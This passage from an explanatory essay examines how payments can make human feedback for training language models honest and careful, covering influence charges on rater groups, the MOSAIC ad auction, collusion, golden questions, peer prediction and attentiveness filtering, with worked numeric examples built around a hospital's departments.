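In a further simulation, without a language model, Sun and colleagues tested how the charge affects what a group gains or loses from small lies. They drew random preferences over ten outcomes for five groups, repeated this 100,000 times, and had one group move some reported reward from its least preferred outcome to its favourite. Moving 0.01 raised the outcome's value to the group by 0.0087 on average, but left it 0.0008 worse off after the charge. Moving 0.001 raised the value by 0.0011 and left the group 0.00001 worse off after the charge. Halving a small lie roughly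 halves the gain without charges but cuts the loss with charges to a quarter, so a group loses very little by rounding its numbers or exaggerating slightly.

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that the experiments "further confirm the practical implications" of their results. The experiments do confirm that a rater can gain from crude misreports on a real model. The finding that truth is best after the charge is weaker evidence, because the proof that honesty is dominant guarantees this result for any fixed set of models, whatever their scores.

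In practice, the set of models might not be fixed. If the provider trains one of the component models on a reward model that group 1 supplied, group 1 can change the set by misreporting, and the guarantee fails for the same reason it does with saved models. The provider could avoid this by training the component models on general traits such as brevity or humour before asking the groups anything.

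No people submitted reports in these experiments, so the results can't show whether people would understand or trust the charge. The experiments also tested only two tactics on the language model. That model, Llama 2, dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. This affects how much computing the extra runs need and how well blended models approximate full training, but not the algebra of the charge.

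### Charging for a reply instead of a model

Advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies can't wait for the model to be retrained, because each query may involve different advertisers. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), Soumalias, Curry and Seuken propose MOSAIC, an auction that doesn't change the model or require access to its weights. For each query, the platform generates a handful of candidate replies and scores them with the advertisers' reward functions. It then draws one at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be chosen. As the platform generates more candidates, the result approaches what the best fine-tuned model would have written.

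The hospital can show why this saves so much work. With a KL penalty, the highest score that the other groups' part of the objective can reach has a formula. For $m$ candidates drawn from the initial model, the estimate is

$$\lambda \ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} e^{R_{-i}(y)/\lambda}\Big),$$

where $R_{-i}(y)$ is the sum of the others' weighted rewards for candidate $y$. If the candidates are A, B and C, leaving out the emergency department gives $0.2\ln\big((e^{1}+e^{3.5}+e^{5})/3\big) = 0.824$. This is the oncologists' best score from the earlier example, and the hospital no longer has to train a model to find it.

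Soumalias and colleagues explain that VCG charges lose their guarantee if the provider doesn't reach the optimum. This can happen when the provider chooses from a limited list of candidates, and also in ordinary training. Suppose the hospital stops training its final model when the summed rewards have had only half their effect. An honest emergency department then keeps 0.461. If it overstates B as 0.9, stopping early produces the same model as full training on honest reports, and the department keeps 0.467. The lie helps everyone here, but if the oncologists also correct for the shortfall, the model overshoots.

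MOSAIC keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy even though it uses a limited list of candidate replies. The exponential formula gives the best mix of the candidates on that list, so a charge based on the list can still be exact. A short list does, however, lower the quality of the reply.

A list of candidate replies drawn from an ordinary model may contain none that any advertiser wants. The platform can therefore give the model information about the advertisers before it generates the candidates. Soumalias and colleagues found that this significantly improved social welfare. In experiments with publicly available language models, they report high advertiser value and platform revenue with little computation.

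The auction generates new candidate replies for every query. At 20 candidates per query, for example, a million queries would take 20 million replies, whereas the hospital does its two extra training runs only once. So the auction suits a platform that earns money from each reply and constantly gets new advertisers, while two departments that will share a model for a year may do better with retraining. The person who typed the query doesn't bid, so they have to rely on the platform to weigh user satisfaction against what advertisers offer.

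### Raters expect wages

Contractors who label answers for a living would not agree to pay for giving feedback, but the provider could deduct each charge from a fixed fee. With a fee of 0.5, a rater charged 0.191 would receive 0.309, and a rater charged 0.459 would receive 0.041.

This deals with the bill, but the contractor may still not care how the model answers. If so, she can report that all answers are equally good and keep the whole fee. Her report is true to her own preferences, but the developer learns nothing from it. Charges restrain people who want influence, but they can't make an indifferent person compare two answers carefully, which is the purpose of a quality bonus.

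### What a point of reward is worth

Influence charges work only if reward and money are measured on the same scale. In the RLHF Game, every group's favourite answer can be worth 1 per member, but the game doesn't set a dollar value for that 1. Suppose the hospital chooses an exchange rate that makes the charges feel half as large to the emergency department as they should. The department then ends up with 0.562 if it reports honestly and 0.592 if it reports C as worthless, so it again gains by exaggerating. If the charges feel twice as large as they should, the department ends up with 0.276 if it reports honestly and 0.302 if it reports no preference at all, so it does better by withholding its opinion from the hospital.

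The best approach is to ask raters from the start to state in money how much they value an outcome. Advertisers already decide what a customer's attention is worth to them, and a firm can estimate what it saves if a model drafts its contracts properly. But a physician would find it much harder to put a price on a clearer explanation of uncertainty.

Asking for money values strengthens the complaint that rich groups can buy influence. A private clinic chain may offer $30,000 for short answers when a public hospital can offer only $20,000 for long ones, even if the long answers would help more patients. The provider can compensate by weighting the groups differently, as long as it sets the weights before anyone reports. If it counts the public hospital's value double, long answers win by 40,000 to 30,000. The hospital then pays $15,000, the lowest value at which it would still have won, and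 honest reporting remains a dominant strategy for both groups. But someone has to choose the weights, and the groups will argue about them.

### Collusion and false identities

The proof that honesty is dominant considers one group at a time, so it doesn't rule out two groups gaining by lying together. Suppose two groups of 3 people each want answer X and a group of 10 wants answer Y. Everyone values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. The initial model writes both equally often, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If all are honest, the model writes Y almost every time. If the two small groups each claim to have 11 members, it writes X instead, and the group of 10 loses nearly all the value it would have had. Each small group pays only about 0.001, because the other's false report would have been enough for X to win.

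The plan requires each small group to trust its partner to exaggerate too. If one group claims 11 members and its partner honestly reports 3, X still wins, but the group that exaggerated pays 7 for a result worth 3 to it. A single group of 6 that registers as two groups avoids this risk because it controls both reports.

A provider that knows its clients can defend itself by checking who they are and how many members they have. A hospital, for example, knows how many oncologists it employs. With verified sizes of 3, 3 and 10, the plan above fails because the small groups already give X the highest reward on the scale and cannot raise it further. Groups with milder preferences could still agree to overstate them together. An open online service may also struggle to tell whether two accounts belong to the same customer.

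### Where the money goes

The two departments pay 0.381 in total. Returning it in equal shares would restore the incentive to lie, because each department would recover half of its own charge and receive half of the other's. The emergency department would then get 0.658 if both departments were honest and 0.675 if it reported C as worthless.

A department's refund has to depend only on what the other departments report. The hospital could calculate what the oncologists would have paid if they were the only group, which is 0.111, and give half of that to the emergency department. If it does the same for the oncologists, each department keeps 0.522 instead of 0.467. The remaining 0.270 has to go to someone who takes no part in the reporting.

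The most natural use of the money is to help pay for training, but departments that disagree pay about ten times as much as departments that agree, while the computing cost is the same. A fixed fee could cover a shortfall. But if a department can stay out and still use the model, it would be better off doing so once the fee exceeds 0.165, so the hospital might have to restrict access to departments that contribute.

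### Fairness rules and direct training on comparisons

Many developers who worry about fairness would rather not maximise a sum. They can't use the influence charge if they maximise the value to the worst-off group, and Sun and colleagues add that they can't use it with Nash social welfare either. Nash social welfare multiplies the groups' values together, so a model that gives one group almost nothing scores badly.

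Suppose the model must answer X or Y, the only answers that both departments value. The oncologists value X at 0.5 and Y at 0.4. If the emergency department reports 0.8 for X and 0.9 for Y, the products of the two departments' values are 0.40 and 0.36, so the rule picks X. If it reports 0.1 and 0.15, the products are 0.05 and 0.06, so the rule picks Y. An emergency department with the higher values would therefore gain 0.1 by reporting the lower ones. To deter this, the charge for the lower report must be at least 0.1 more than the charge for the higher one. But a department that has the lower values gains only 0.05 from getting Y instead of X, so it wouldn't pay the extra 0.1.

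Charges can make a rule truthful exactly when the rule satisfies cycle monotonicity, a condition that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987. The condition applies to every loop of possible preferences. Each step in a loop is assigned the amount that a group with those preferences gains by reporting them instead of the preferences before them, and no loop's gains may add up to less than zero. The loop in this example has two steps and adds up to 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so no charges can make the rule truthful. Sun and colleagues call the condition complex to check and leave the search for simpler tests to future work.

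A provider who wants both fairness and charges can keep the sum and give disadvantaged groups more weight in advance. This protects groups the provider already knows to be disadvantaged. Unlike the worst-off rule, it can't respond when a group turns out to be badly served, because that response would give groups a reason to make themselves look badly served.

The influence charge also needs a reward model from each group, while many developers skip that step. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. If everyone's comparisons go into one pool, the result doesn't maximise a sum of the groups' reported values, and the formula has nothing to work with. The provider could train a small model on each group's comparisons instead and recover a reward from it by turning the usual solution round:

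$$r(y) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{init}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Any constant added to all the scores cancels when the provider subtracts one score from another to get the charge, but errors in the scores can make misreporting profitable. A reward gap estimated from 100 evenly split comparisons is typically off by about 0.2. If that error is split evenly between the two answers, each score is off by 0.1, which can leave a rater room to gain 0.2 by misreporting. The scores are also on the wrong scale for setting charges, because a Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently a group picks one answer, not how much the group would pay to get it.

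### Who could realistically be charged

Firms that split the cost of a fine-tuned model come closest to what the theory assumes. There are few of them, they sign contracts under their own names, and they have budgets and already expect to pay something. With three or four firms, the extra training runs may cost less than a dispute about which of them reported their reward models honestly. Advertisers also fit, because they already bid against each other for attention. Departments of one hospital are a borderline case. Management can move money between their budgets, but a charge has less effect on a department head who expects next year's budget to make up for it.

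Hired raters are a poor fit for these charges because most have no stake in how the model behaves. Members of the public do have a stake, but each has so little influence that collecting a payment could cost more than the payment itself. In the earlier two-answer calculation, with a thousand raters and $\lambda = 0.2$, nobody could gain more than 0.0014 by lying. Charging is also objectionable in principle where raters have what Coyne calls authority. If developers consult a representative sample because those people have a right to decide how a chatbot handles a disputed election, charging them for influence would make that right depend on what they can afford.

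## Why paying raters for careful work is a different remedy

Suppose the hospital hires a contractor to label pairs of medical answers at a fixed rate per pair. She doesn't care how the hospital's model writes. Reading two answers properly takes her two minutes and clicking on one at random takes two seconds, so she needs a reason to read them. The emergency physicians have read every answer with care, but they need a reason not to exaggerate. Money can help with both problems, but the hospital would pay the contractor for careful work and charge the physicians.

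An influence charge offsets a group's stake in the model and does not depend on how carefully the group prepared its report. A quality bonus pays a rater based on checks of the care or honesty of the labels. It compensates the rater for effort, and the theory behind it assumes that the rater weighs only pay against effort, unlike the strategic raters that Kleine Buening and colleagues study.

### Test questions with known answers

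The simplest check is to mix in some questions whose answers the company already knows, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, work out what a bonus based on these questions can achieve. They note that label noise often exceeds 20% in real preference datasets. A company can't use the finished model to trace bad labels, because the training data mixes the work of many people and AI systems.

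In their model, the company is the principal and the rater is the agent. The rater chooses a level of commitment $\theta$ that the company can't see. In one version, she labels carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If she always gets the golden questions right when she is careful, she answers a share $(1+\theta)/2$ of them correctly. The company would therefore estimate $\theta$ at 0.8 if she got 90% right.

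1. The company announces a base wage $W_0$, a bonus $W_b$ and a pass mark.
2. The rater chooses $\theta$, weighing the money she expects against the effort. She can also turn the job down.
3. The company estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood from her labels on $n$ golden questions, and pays the bonus if the estimate passes.

If a rater is comfortably above the pass mark and her effort is fixed, her probability of failing by bad luck falls exponentially in the number of golden questions, $n$. But a rater who knows that more questions make the test more accurate can work less and stay closer to the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this response, the variance of the test result shrinks only at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, and that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate while keeping effort at the level the company wants.

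The normal distribution gives the easiest case to calculate. Suppose each golden question yields a score that equals $\theta$ on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater passes if her average score reaches $\tau$. The benefit to her of raising $\theta$ slightly is

$$W_b\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}$$

per unit, and she stops where this equals the cost of the extra effort. If one more unit of $\theta$ costs her as much as the bonus is worth, then with 100 questions she stays 0.17 above the pass mark and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400 questions she cuts the margin to 0.10 and still fails 2.1% of the time. Had she kept the old margin, she would have failed only 0.04% of the time.

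These failures cost the company money. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk, so a rater who might lose the bonus through bad luck wants higher pay to take the job. The company's shortfall, compared with what it would get if it could dictate her effort, therefore shrinks at the same slow rate. If the company instead sets an amount for each golden question and pays the average, the shortfall shrinks faster, at a rate of $1/n$, but the company has less control over how careful she is.

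The theory leads to two criteria for choosing golden questions. Their answers should be highly certain, because a careful rater may choose either response when people are evenly divided. They should also look like the ordinary questions, or raters will answer only the golden ones carefully. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, with candidates drawn from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

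They then tried this on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Participants earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right. For half of them, the golden questions looked like all the others. For the rest, the same two questions contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1", as attention checks in surveys often do.

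| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. One answer out of seven is worth 14 points, so both gaps amount to less than one answer per person. The gaps differ by 4 points, and with 45 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 5. The experiment also offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

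Paying for accuracy is also harder when raters can consult an AI. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) addresses an earlier finding that such pay stops working as AI improves, because the payments needed to keep people making an effort grow without limit. Suppose an AI's suggested label is right 90% of the time, and a rater can make sure the label is right by spending 10 pence worth of effort checking it. Checking raises her chance of being correct by only 10 percentage points, so she must be paid at least £1 per correct label to make it worthwhile. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she must be paid at least £10. Yin and colleagues propose tying pay to audits, which they say can keep effort above zero at a finite cost.

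Golden questions chosen by a reward model may be especially vulnerable to contractors who paste everything into a chatbot. The pairs on which the reward model is most confident are probably easy for the chatbot too, so these contractors would likely pass.

### Paying raters by comparing them with each other

When nobody knows the right answer, a provider can still pay raters based on how their labels compare with each other's. Economists and computer scientists call these payments peer prediction. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, but this can reward careless raters more than careful ones. Suppose each careful rater spots the better of two answers 80% of the time. Two such raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while two who always click on the first answer agree every time without reading either answer.

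Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, get round this with a bonus and a penalty. Suppose a rater compares answer A with answer B. The provider brings in a third answer, C, and finds a second rater who compared C with B and a third rater who compared C with A. Write $s = 1$ for a rater who picks the answer named first and $s = -1$ for one who picks the other. The first rater is paid

$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3.$$

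If she picks A over B, she gets 2 when the other two labels put A above C and C above B, which supports her choice. She loses 2 when they put B above C and C above A, which contradicts it. Otherwise she gets nothing.

Suppose the raters are right 80% of the time and all six quality rankings of A, B and C are equally likely at first. If the first rater reads A and B and judges A better, she should expect the second rater to pick C over B 56% of the time and the third to pick C over A 44% of the time. Picking A then earns her 0.24 points on average, and picking B loses her 0.24. Her expected pay is zero if she clicks without reading. It is also zero if everyone always clicks on the first answer, because the bonus and the penalty cancel. If she needs at least 10 pence to make reading the answers worth the effort, each point has to be worth at least 42 pence.

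Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this payment. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters behave alike, except one where everyone reverses every label, which pays the same. On real data about sushi and music preferences, honest reports earned more than false ones, although the data did not fully fit the theory's assumptions.

The honest equilibrium requires raters to be noisy observers of the same underlying order. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar requirement for a simpler scheme, which asks raters to rank items and pays them for each pair that they and another rater put in the same order. Raters may differ in accuracy, but each rater's ranking must be more likely to respect the true order than to reverse it, and raters must have no reason to expect a particular item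 to win before they look. An honest comparison is then more likely to match another rater's than to contradict it. If the others are honest, honesty also gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other report would.

Both conditions matter. Suppose raters are still right 80% of the time, but everyone knows from experience that the long answer is better in 95% of pairs. A rater who reads one pair and judges the short answer better should still expect a colleague to pick the long one about 70% of the time. If she is paid for agreement, she will earn more on average by picking the long answer regardless of what she has read.

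The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards unpopular answers more fairly. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer, and the scheme pays extra for answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. If 30% of raters prefer the long answer and the average prediction was 20%, the raters who chose it earn a bonus even though they are a minority. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each rater should expect her honest answer to do well. *Carrot and Stick* points out the drawback that raters have to make predictions as well as give answers.

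### Effort and honesty in one model

A rater can be lazy, dishonest or both, and a payment that corrects one fault may not correct the other. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model effort and truthfulness together in a principal-agent model of pairwise feedback. They say a good payment scheme should have three properties: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, $\omega$-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness.

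In an uninformed equilibrium, raters' labels are unrelated to what they think of the answers, and no rater gains by changing alone. Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is weaker than strategyproofness because it requires honesty to be a rater's best choice only when the others are honest too. The third property concerns effort.

Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. This is a research plan, and they don't claim to have shown that any scheme meets all three.

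The first property is hard to secure. If everyone else always clicks on the first answer, the bonus-penalty payment gives a rater zero whatever she does, so she has no reason to start reading. Earlier work mostly settled for making this lazy equilibrium pay badly instead of eliminating it. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes a standard called informed truthfulness, under which honesty is an equilibrium and pays strictly more than any equilibrium in which answers are unrelated to raters' real opinions. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) reaches a comparable result that accounts for effort. Workers are best off in the equilibrium where they make an effort and report truthfully. Golden questions avoid the lazy equilibrium because the right answer doesn't depend on what other raters do.

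### Whether a bonus can also stop tactics

Nothing prevents a provider from offering a bonus to raters who do have a stake in the model. Suppose a misreport is worth $g$ to a rater and lowers her chance of earning a bonus $b$ by $d$. She loses $bd$ in expected bonus, so honesty is at least as good as the misreport when

$$b \ge \frac{g}{d}.$$

The emergency department gained 0.122 from its polarised report. If that report lowered its chance of a bonus by 5 percentage points, the bonus would have to be at least 0.122/0.05 = 2.44 to offset that gain. On the same scale, a model that always gave the department's favourite answer would be worth 1 to the department, so the hospital would be paying it more than twice that amount to prevent one misreport.

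A rater with little influence needs a much smaller bonus. With a thousand raters and a weak penalty, nobody could gain more than 0.0014 by misreporting, so a bonus of 0.028 would be enough at the same $d$. But a rater with so little to gain would be unlikely to misreport even without the bonus.

The outcome depends on $d$, and with golden questions a tactical rater can make it very small. Suppose she always picks the shorter answer. She loses the bonus only if the shorter answer to one of the golden questions is plainly wrong, which might happen in one test out of twenty. She can reduce this risk by misreporting only on pairs where sensible people disagree. Liu and colleagues' first criterion is that golden questions have certain answers, so a company that follows it will never use such a pair as a test. She can therefore avoid misreporting on golden questions without recognising them, as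 long as she can tell which pairs are a matter of taste.

Some tactics do require a lie about a plain fact, and a bonus can work against those. The two raters who ranked answer A below C had to label C as better even though it contained an obvious mistake. If one in ten such pairs is a golden question, a rater who tells this lie 20 times has an 88% chance of failing at least one golden question, and a bonus of 0.14 would outweigh a gain of 0.122. But she could respond by ranking A below an answer that is merely mediocre.

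Suppose the bonus instead depends on whether the rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague. If a share $p$ of her colleagues would pick the answer she honestly prefers, she matches with probability $p$ if she is honest and $1-p$ if she switches, so $d = 2p-1$.

| Colleagues who would pick her honest choice | $d$ | Bonus needed when $g = 0.122$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
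| 52.5% | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 0 | No bonus is large enough |
| 30% | −0.40 | Any bonus adds to the reward for switching |

On contested questions $p$ is close to a half, so the bonus is weakest on the questions that raters have reason to fight over. When $p$ is below a half, the bonus discourages honesty. Chen and colleagues give an example from peer review, in which an evaluator who expects colleagues to mark almost every submission as acceptable will do the same, even for one that she privately thinks is weak.

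In a hospital with 70 emergency physicians and 30 oncologists, an agreement bonus would give the oncologists a reason to label short answers as better, even if none of them cared how the model wrote. If they all did so, the labels would show unanimous support for short answers, and the developer would not learn that the oncologists disagreed.

The same bonus can encourage raters in the majority to exaggerate. Suppose 60% of the other labels favour the short answer. An emergency physician who honestly picks it 73% of the time matches a colleague 54.6% of the time, but she would match 60% of the time if she always picked it. The bonus would then pay her more for a misreport that already moves the model in her favour.

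Even with the bonus-penalty payment and the condition on rankings, agreement between raters doesn't work as a basis for payment here. Both assume that raters are trying to identify the same order, and two departments with different tastes have no such order to identify. An influence charge avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which department is right.

A provider could still use both payments. For example, it could charge the departments for their influence on style and pay them a bonus for answering questions about drug doses correctly. The bonus doesn't change the incentives created by the charge, as long as it depends only on the dose questions and those answers play no part in the reports on style.

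### Users whom nobody pays

For people who compare responses while using a chatbot, Cai and Li suggest filtering instead of paying. The company estimates how attentive each user is and trains only on the attentive users' labels. To make this estimate, it generates the two responses with different models, one of which is known to be better on average. An attentive user should prefer the better model's response more often than not, while a careless user picks each about equally often.

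If the better model wins a share $\mu$ of careful comparisons, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$\frac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \frac12\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, a fully attentive user picks the better model about 70 times in 100, and someone tossing a coin picks it about 50 times. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates each user's $\eta$ from their choices and the current guess about how attentiveness varies among users, updates that guess from the estimates, and repeats both steps.

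A user's choices alone can't determine how attentive the user is. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta = 1$) with $\mu = 0.6$, or barely attentive ($\eta = 0.2$) with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li therefore assume for most of their analysis that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users, and suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it by labelling a few tens of samples. They report that filtering by attentiveness improved the models they trained on the remaining labels.

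The estimate uses only how often a user picks the better model's response, not the prompts or the responses themselves. This is convenient for the company, but an unusual taste can look like carelessness. If the weaker model writes more briefly, a user who likes brevity may choose its responses half the time. The filter would give this user an $\eta$ of zero and discard their honest, careful labels.

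The filter might also remove a user who misreports crudely, such as by always clicking on the shorter response, if the two models' responses are shorter equally often. A user who misreports more selectively would pass. Suppose she makes 100 comparisons and answers 80 honestly, picking the better model in 56 of those. On the other 20, which concern something she wants to change, she always picks the shorter response, and half of those come from each model. In total, she picks the better model 66 times, which gives her an estimated attentiveness of 0.8. An honest and fully attentive user would often score that low by chance, so a filter strict enough to exclude her would also exclude many honest users.
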